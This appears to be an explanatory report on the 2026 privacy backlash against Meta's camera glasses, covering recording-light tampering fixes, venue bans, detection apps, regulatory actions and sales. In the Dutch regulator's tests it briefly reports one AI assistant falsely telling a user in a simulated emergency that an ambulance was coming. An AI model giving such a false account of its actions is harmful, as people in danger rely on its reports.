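Benoit's strategies include correcting the problem, so the same measure can improve Meta's image and protect people. A practical test for protection is whether the measure would still help if nobody had heard about it. A camera that shuts off when someone covers the recording light protects bystanders who have never heard of the feature, while Jenner's advertisements don't protect them at all. Private Processing would pass the test once it was running, but so far Meta has only announced it.

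Pero himself supplied a good list to check. In his June article, he named three things that Meta could have done with its new frames and hadn't:

| What Pero found missing in June | What Meta had done by the end of Connect |
|---|---|
| Better protection against tampering with the recording light | Released updates in July and August that disable the camera |
| An optional cover for the camera | Announced no cover, but introduced a pair without a camera |
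| A better approach to users' data | Let wearers opt out of storage and human review of AI images, and promised Private Processing |

By this standard Meta did well in three months, better than "cleanup campaign" suggests. The new tampering protection, reported in *Meta addresses LED tampering on its AI glasses* (Hutchinson, 2026) among other places, came only two weeks after Pero had concluded that Meta's attitude wasn't changing. Engineers had probably been working on it while Bosworth was talking about social learning, so it is risky to infer Meta's plans from what its executives say at a launch.

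Oddly, Pero's September article doesn't discuss the opt-out, although Meta announced it on the day of the keynote and wearers could use it much sooner than Private Processing. Meta loses training data from every wearer who opts out. It also annoyed customers by disabling the cameras on thousands of glasses they had paid for. These losses are useful evidence of whether Meta's response went beyond public relations, because a celebrity campaign, by contrast, is meant to pay for itself.

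Meta's decision to make wearers opt out of storage and review is less encouraging. Few people change their settings, so an opt-in would protect most owners better. Applying Private Processing to every visual question would be even stronger evidence that Connect was more than a public-relations cleanup.

Other evidence would have to come from outside the company or from its files. Meta could publish its tests of how visible the recording light is in sunlight and let others repeat them. Researchers could repeat the Sydney study to see whether Instagram has fewer covert pickup videos a year later. The California lawsuit might also produce internal messages about why and when Meta made these decisions, if it gets far enough for the plaintiffs to demand them.

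Tangermann (2026), in *Meta Working on "Kill Switch" in Face of Overwhelming Disgust*, reported in August that Meta had patented a system of "secure hardware-enforced" sensor privacy with a switch to mute or lock the sensors. The wearer would depend less on software to keep the camera and microphones off, which would help a wearer who wants to reassure a friend. The patent is promising, but it isn't enough, because companies patent many things they never build, and the switch would do little to stop a wearer from filming secretly if he controls it.

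### Meta's replies and the Christmas campaign

Meta doesn't seem to have answered Pero's article directly. Zuckerberg had addressed the underlying question a few days earlier in an interview with NBC News, which Smalls described, citing New York magazine's Intelligencer. He said the "pervert glasses" label would be "under control" and didn't seem to be affecting how people felt about the glasses overall. He compared tampering to the adversarial games on any platform, where some people try to do bad things and the company keeps defending against them.

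If he meant this, Meta had little reason to run a cleanup. But chief executives rarely admit that a nickname is hurting their product. By September 1 Meta was already paying for billboards to explain the recording light, so it evidently thought the public needed to understand the glasses better.

Meta's main advertising since Connect has had a different theme. In November, the company released a Christmas campaign called "Stay in the Moment", which the agency Mother made in Los Angeles. According to Engage's *Meta, la campagna di Natale firmata Mother LA punta sugli occhiali smart* (2026), Tom Noakes's film for the campaign shows a mother watching her daughter's school play without a screen in front of her. Meta is running the campaign on social media and outdoor sites. Reason Why's *Meta propone dejar de grabar los momentos importantes con el móvil* (2026) says the campaign promotes the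 glasses as a way to record memories without looking at a phone.

MarketingNews' *Menos pantallas y más emociones* (2026) called it emotional marketing that defends human relationships against dependence on phones. For years, Meta's executives have compared the glasses to phones to argue that the glasses are no worse. This marketing cleverly uses the comparison as a reason to buy them, since a parent who films a play with a phone watches it through a screen.

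Pero could reasonably cite the film as support, because it replaces the image of a man filming a stranger with one of a mother and her child. But a company with no image problem might make the same film to sell cameras at Christmas. More About Advertising's *Now Mother performs for Meta glasses* (2026) covered the film mainly as another Silicon Valley account for the agency.

A school play is still a surprising choice. The other children on stage are bystanders, and their parents can't easily tell which adults in the audience are filming. A young actor's parent accused The Economist's correspondent, who was wearing the same kind of glasses, of secretly filming a performance.

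## Venue bans, detection apps, official action and sales

Oslo banned smart glasses in its schools in August. Courts, cinemas and a hacker conference also made rules about the glasses that summer, and some owners stopped wearing theirs. Sales kept growing, but more slowly.

### Rules at the door

New York's courts have one of the strictest rules on smart glasses. It applies in all 1,240 state, county, city, town and village courts (Moon, 2026, *New York is the first US state to ban smart glasses*). Since July 20, it has covered any eyewear or headwear with a camera, microphone, computer or other technology that can record video or audio (Reuters, 2026, *Countries weigh banning smart glasses over privacy concerns*). That would include Ray-Ban Audio, which Meta hadn't announced when the rule took effect. Visitors have to hand the glasses to court staff before they enter, even if the lenses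 are prescription, so a short-sighted witness without a spare pair may struggle to see.

DEF CON, a yearly hacker conference in the United States, reportedly banned smart glasses with no exceptions, according to Ars Technica's *As demand for Meta AI glasses explodes* (2026). Attendees with prescription smart glasses were expected to bring "non-violating eyewear". Fear of new technology is an unlikely reason for the ban, since people who attend DEF CON take devices apart for fun.

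British cinemas have been more cautious. The UK Cinema Association said many operators have policies "to prohibit and/or restrict the wearing of camera-enabled smart glasses" (Constantin, 2026, *Meta smart glasses*). It cited piracy and customers' privacy, and knew of no member with an outright ban. It acknowledged that smart glasses can show subtitles and help people with sight or hearing loss. Because the association's wording concerns cameras, a cinema that follows it would have no reason to turn away someone wearing Ray-Ban Audio.

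Constantin found that the association had published similar advice in 2014, in response to Google Glass. The 2014 advice says customers shouldn't bring wearables that record images into an auditorium, even when no film is playing, and that staff may ask anyone wearing one to leave. Phil Clapp, who ran the association then and still does, called the approach precautionary because it was "generally more difficult to detect when they are and are not recording". Some of what looked new in the 2026 backlash was therefore older advice that had become relevant again.

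The other institutions on Constantin's list include American school districts, the US immigration agency ICE, NBA arenas and a British pub chain. Constantin argued that these different institutions had the same practical problem because their staff can't tell whether a person wearing the glasses is recording. MediaPost's *Meta Smart Glasses Banned In England, Wales Courtrooms* (2026) reported that courts in England and Wales banned Meta's glasses in August. Those courts already restricted photography and filming, so the ban shows very little about public opinion.

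In October, after Connect, Norway's government said it planned to propose a temporary ban on AI glasses in places where the public regularly gathers, including parks, beaches, museums and shopping centres. The ban would go much further than any of the venue rules because it would apply outdoors and in places where people may normally take photos. In mid-November, *Some places have already banned AI glasses* (Parvez, 2026) said the list of places with bans was still growing. Australia's government had been considering a ban in its own workplaces since September and had asked for advice on what exemptions people might need.

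Meta's measures didn't stop the bans, but ten weeks is a short time in which to expect that. Institutions often take months to write a rule and rarely hurry to withdraw one. If a venue that had banned all smart glasses began allowing pairs without cameras, that would be more informative.

### Lorde and the embarrassed owners

In July, the singer Lorde told the crowd at Madrid's Mad Cool festival that AI glasses were making it harder to know when someone was recording her. "Don't get the glasses," she said, according to Social Media Today. "Not sexy." Thousands of people also film festival headliners with phones, but the performers can see them doing it. Her second remark may have worried Meta more than the first, because the company had partnered with Ray-Ban to make glasses that people would want to be seen wearing.

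The activist group Everyone Hates Elon put up spoof advertisements that showed the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein wearing the glasses. TechRadar's *Meta smart glasses were the best tech I took on my honeymoon* described the advertisements. Its reviewer considered his glasses one of his favourite gadgets, but was unsure whether he would keep using them.

Other owners felt similarly. In July 2026, Engadget published *The Meta Glasses backlash is changing how (or if) people use them*, for which it interviewed five people who had been enthusiastic about the glasses. Danielle, a travel host in Florida, had enjoyed filming her trips with them. She changed her mind after reading about the contractors who reviewed intimate footage, and then about men who used the glasses to harass women. She hasn't worn them since, and called them "a fancy paper weight".

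She was the only one of the five who had stopped completely. Christian Eisenbarth, a videographer in Los Angeles, had received a pair from his girlfriend but hadn't used them outside his home because he was afraid people would call him a creep. Martino Wong still wore his, but in crowded places he sometimes folded them and hung them on his shirt to show he wasn't using them. Will Kujawa, a video producer, hadn't bought a pair yet and was having second thoughts after people told him online that anyone who wore them was basically a predator. Jeremy, a photographer, used his as much as before, mostly for music and family videos, though he had turned off cloud uploads.

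None of them had had an unpleasant comment or encounter in person. They had changed their behaviour because of what they read online and what they imagined strangers were thinking. Such worries can still be a strong deterrent, but five people are too few to show how common they are, and most of the five make videos or photos for a living. Creators spend more time online than most owners and have a public reputation to protect. Wong thought the backlash was more prominent in English-speaking parts of the internet, so owners elsewhere may hardly have noticed it.

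### How the detection apps work

Some bystanders have tried to identify the glasses with their phones. The best-known app is Nearby Glasses, which Yves Jeanrenaud, a professor, wrote and released as free, open-source software. By mid-August it had passed 100,000 downloads on Google Play, Hong reported. Pawel Szydlowski, a Polish programmer, released a similar iPhone app called Zuckoff in August. Zuckoff had about 5,000 users by September, according to a Business Insider report relayed by Slashdot's *'Zuckoff' App Detects Meta Smartglasses* (2026). Szydlowski said that European Union regulators had asked him for more information about the app.

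Both apps rely on Bluetooth advertisements, the short radio messages that the glasses send so that a phone can find and connect to them. An advertisement can include the device's name and a company identifier, a number that the Bluetooth standards body assigns to each manufacturer. Any phone in range can read these without connecting to the glasses. Devices often change the address they broadcast from to prevent tracking, but this doesn't hide the company identifier.

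The Nearby Glasses app compares the names and identifiers it receives with a list that includes Meta, Luxottica and Snap, and notifies the user of any match. *The Dutch data protection authority's tests of six AI camera glasses* (2026) notes that the iPhone version can't keep scanning in the background. An iPhone owner would have to open the app when entering a café, while the Android version can run in a pocket.

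Zuckoff also estimates how far away the glasses are. Apps normally estimate distance from signal strength. In open air, the power a phone receives falls to about a quarter when the distance doubles, so a weak signal suggests a distant device. But human bodies absorb Bluetooth signals, and walls and metal reflect them, so glasses two metres away with a person in between can seem farther away than glasses across an empty room.

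False alarms happen because a company identifier belongs to a manufacturer rather than a product, so an app may mistake a neighbour's Meta VR headset for glasses. Ray-Ban Audio probably causes false alarms too, since it comes from the same companies as the camera models and the app would have to tell them apart by device name. The apps also miss some glasses. Nearby Glasses can't detect brands that aren't on its list, such as cheap imitations, and many Bluetooth devices send fewer advertisements once connected to a phone.

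Even a correct alert shows only that the glasses are nearby. The Bluetooth advertisements that the apps detect aren't designed to report whether the camera is on, and a wearer can record without transmitting anything because the glasses store the video until later. Szydlowski argued that people have "the right to at least know that someone is recording", but his app can't tell them whether anyone is. Jeanrenaud acknowledges this kind of limitation and calls his app "still an imperfect approach".

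An alert could also lead someone to confront a person who has done nothing wrong, such as a blind woman using her glasses to read a sign. The download figures show that some people wanted a better warning than the recording light, but they don't show how many kept the app or how often it helped them. In 2025, the two companies sold seventy pairs of glasses for every download of Nearby Glasses.

### The Texas investigation

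Ken Paxton, the attorney general of Texas, opened an investigation into Meta's smart glasses in May 2026. Biometric Update reported that he was examining whether people were illegally recorded or monitored through the glasses, and whether biometric data was collected from people who hadn't been properly told or asked. Texas had obtained a $1.4 billion settlement from Meta over its earlier collection and use of facial data.

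Paxton doesn't seem to have announced any findings by early December. A biometric claim may be difficult to prove for the glasses sold to the public, because an ordinary photo of a face isn't the same as a template made from it, and Meta never switched on NameTag. The case would be stronger if investigators found that Meta had made templates of bystanders' faces while developing NameTag.

### Germany and the recording light

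Germany bans devices whose design makes them especially suitable for secret recording. On August 12, the digital rights group HateAid filed a criminal complaint against Meta and companies that sell the glasses, arguing that the launch of the Ray-Ban Meta Wayfarer in particular broke German privacy law (Reuters, *German advocacy group lodges criminal complaint over Meta AI glasses*, 2026). Anyone can file such a complaint (Notebookcheck, *Ray-Ban Meta glasses hit with a criminal complaint in Germany*, 2026), and prosecutors then decide whether to act on it.

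The Federal Network Agency, which enforces the ban, told Reuters that it was monitoring the market but hadn't opened a formal investigation. It considers the glasses legal to sell and own as long as they clearly signal that they are recording. Without their small white LED, the glasses might therefore be illegal in Germany. Hamburg's data protection authority had found the light too faint in daylight, which makes it hard to consider it a clear signal.

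The Bundesrat, which represents Germany's state governments, wants to avoid that argument and has asked the federal government to extend the ban to devices technically capable of recording unnoticed, with an exception for people who need them because of a disability. The request isn't law, and lawmakers would have to word any extension carefully, or it might ban phones too.

On November 24, the Federation of German Consumer Organisations (vzbv) announced a suit against Ray-Ban at Berlin's higher regional court. vzbv says Ray-Ban's online shop doesn't tell buyers that they themselves may be legally responsible when the glasses collect other people's data. vzbv has also started proceedings against Meta, arguing that its advertising is misleading and that a small blinking light isn't enough to inform people in public. Both companies had refused to sign a declaration promising to stop.

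vzbv's case against Ray-Ban could change what shoppers see even if nothing about the glasses changes. A clear warning at the checkout that the buyer may be breaking the law would probably put off more people than a nickname.

### The Dutch tests and lawsuit

The Dutch data protection authority (AP) advised consumers on November 19 not to buy general-purpose AI camera glasses for now. It had tested six pairs in September and October. Only one had a recording light that stood out from some distance in everyday lighting, and five kept recording after the testers covered the light, although the manufacturers said this shouldn't be possible.

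AP also found that a stranger nearby could take control of several of the pairs without the owner's login details, then take pictures or retrieve those still on the glasses. Unlike most of the dangers in the dispute, this one comes from someone who isn't wearing the glasses, and it threatens both the wearer and the people around them. One pair made a recording without its user noticing. In a simulated medical emergency, another told the user that an ambulance was on its way when nobody had called one, UNN reported, citing Reuters.

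AP didn't name the brands. Meta leads the market, so its glasses may well have been among the six. But TCL's RayNeo, Rokid and HTC also sell camera glasses in the Netherlands, so the faults can't all be assumed to be Meta's. An independent test had already found that Meta's August update stopped the camera when someone covered the light, so a Meta pair with that update could have been the exception.

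The Dutch Consumers' Association examined Meta's glasses specifically, concluded that wearers can film fairly easily without people nearby realising, and called for a European ban on the glasses in their current form, according to IO+'s *Consumer Association warns*. In October, Dutch consumer groups sued Meta, alleging that the glasses break privacy law. The Dutch data protection authority (AP) can fine companies for unlawful use of personal data but can't ban a product by itself, as bans are a matter for product safety authorities.

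### Other regulators

France's CNIL made smart glasses a priority of its 2026 presidency of the G7 group of data protection authorities and announced an action plan on them in June. *G7 DPAs compendium of approaches on smart glasses* (2026) covers court proceedings and supervision in the member countries. The European Data Protection Board has commissioned a report on the glasses' "social acceptability", which is close to what Meta's executives call social norms. The European Commission hasn't proposed a law aimed at smart glasses, but Veronika Cifrová Ostrihoňová, a member of the European Parliament, has urged it to consider action.

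In late July, South Korea's regulator met Samsung to discuss a light or sound that would alert people to the camera on the company's glasses, which weren't yet on sale. In China, ten companies signed a voluntary code on AI glasses in June, but a state newspaper found stickers for covering the indicator light on sale online for 2 to 10 yuan, or less than two dollars.

The main actions stood as follows in early December:

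| Action | What it concerns | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Texas investigation, May | Unlawful recording and biometric data | No findings announced |
| HateAid's criminal complaint, August | Sale of a device suited to secret recording | For prosecutors to decide |
| Norway's proposed ban, October | AI glasses in busy public places | Planned, not in force |
| Dutch consumer groups' suit against Meta, October | Breach of privacy law | Preliminary hearing set for November 26 |
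| Bundesrat's request | A wider German ban on secret recording devices | Before lawmakers |
| vzbv's suit against Ray-Ban, November | Missing information for buyers | Filed |
| vzbv's proceedings against Meta, November | Misleading advertising and an inadequate light | Started |

None of these had produced a ruling that the glasses are illegal, and the proposed American class action over contractors' review of footage was also undecided. European organisations account for most of the list, partly because EU law treats an identifiable face as personal data even on a public street, which gives regulators and consumer groups more legal grounds to act.

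### Sales before and after the summer

EssilorLuxottica's sales of AI glasses had grown rapidly before the backlash. The company sold more than seven million pairs in 2025, compared with two million in 2023 and 2024 combined, according to BGR's *New Investigation Reveals Smart Glasses Are Recording Your Most Private Moments*. In its 2026 results, the growth rates for the whole group exclude the effect of exchange rates.

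| Quarter of 2026 | Growth in group revenue | What the company reported about its glasses |
|---|---|---|
| January to March | 10.8% | AI glasses supported growth in North America and Europe |
| April to June | 8.7% | Sales of AI glasses almost doubled |
| July to September | 7.2% | Wearables revenue rose 20% |

The first row comes from EssilorLuxottica's *Q1 2026 Revenue* (2026), the claim about doubling from AFP's *AI glasses help propel EssilorLuxottica sales growth* (2026), and the third row from EssilorLuxottica's *Chiffre d'affaires T3* (2026). ABC Bourse's *EssilorLuxottica ralentit moins que prévu au 3e trimestre* (2026) put third-quarter wearables revenue at €486 million, about 6.5% of the group's total.

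The second- and third-quarter figures aren't quite comparable because wearables also include Nuance Audio, the company's hearing glasses, as EconoTimes' *EssilorLuxottica Reports 20% Wearables Growth as Privacy Scrutiny Builds* (2026) noted. But the hearing glasses can't explain the difference between almost 100% growth and 20%. If AI glasses revenue had doubled again, hearing glasses sales would have had to collapse to bring the total down to €486 million. Reuters also reported, in KSL's *Ray-Ban maker's shares jump as strong eyewear sales temper AI glasses worries*, that sales of the Ray-Ban glasses had slowed compared with earlier in the year.

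Sales followed roughly the pattern one would expect if privacy worries put buyers off. Criticism intensified in late June, and the slower quarter began on July 1. Wearables growth was also weaker in North America, in the high single digits, and much of the criticism was in English.

Several other explanations also fit EssilorLuxottica's figures, which don't show how much each one contributed. The company blamed an increasingly tough comparison in North America, where sales had already risen sharply a year earlier. Some customers probably waited for the new models in September. Others may have chosen the Meta-branded frames launched in June, which may bring EssilorLuxottica less revenue than a Ray-Ban would. Lower prices also reduce revenue per pair, and by July Engadget had found the first-generation Ray-Ban Meta on sale from $224.

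EssilorLuxottica's shares had lost nearly half their value since a record a year earlier, and analysts attributed the start of the slump to investors' concerns about governance and the smart-glasses business, particularly privacy and sales expectations. The shares rose more than 14% on October 21, after the third-quarter results, but this was mostly because of good news about ordinary eyewear and did not show that the privacy problem had gone away.

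These results show almost nothing about the effect of Connect, because the quarter ended a week after the keynote and Ray-Ban Audio didn't go on sale until October. Fourth-quarter results will include the new products and the Christmas campaign, but they will also be hard to interpret. They will be compared with a very strong fourth quarter of 2025, when the group's revenue grew 18.4%, and Google planned to launch its own glasses by the end of the year. Growth could therefore slow even if Meta's response succeeded, and any acceleration might be due more to a $249 starting price than to anything Meta did about privacy.

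### Opinion polls

In a January 2026 CNIL survey, 67% of French respondents said they believed smart glasses threatened privacy. The survey came before most of the events that critics cite, including the Swedish newspapers' investigation, the reports about NameTag and the "pervert glasses" headlines, so that bad publicity can't explain the result.

A single survey also can't show that opinion got worse. A pollster would have to ask similar people the same question before and after the summer, and nobody seems to have published such a comparison. The finding that 85% of American adults want a law requiring a recording indicator doesn't show a decline either, because people who like the glasses could easily support that law. The evidence that opinion worsened during 2026 comes mainly from the bans, the online abuse and the owners who felt embarrassed. It is reasonable evidence, but it reveals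 little about the views of people who don't follow the dispute.

### Why sales can rise while opinion worsens

The sales figures would be consistent with worsening opinion, because buyers are a small minority. For example, a town of 1,000 adults might have ten people who own the glasses and 500 who dislike them. If 20 people owned them a year later and 650 disliked them, ownership would have doubled while opinion worsened, and the 350 people who didn't mind the glasses would still include many potential buyers.

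Someone may agree that smart glasses threaten privacy and still want a pair for listening to podcasts, just as many people distrust Facebook but use it daily. Sales figures also include glasses that their owners no longer wear, such as Danielle's.

The main reason is that the glasses benefit the wearer but reduce other people's privacy. Economists call this an externality, a harm to someone outside the transaction. A woman who doesn't want a stranger to film her has no say in whether he buys the glasses, and her discomfort doesn't raise the price he pays. Sales figures therefore can't measure her objection.

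Bans and social disapproval shift some of that burden to the wearer. Glasses are less useful if their owner has to take them off in court, at the cinema and at a friend's house, which is especially inconvenient for people who need them to see. Kujawa told Engadget that he might still buy a pair with prescription lenses for his video shoots, but would carry ordinary glasses as a backup.
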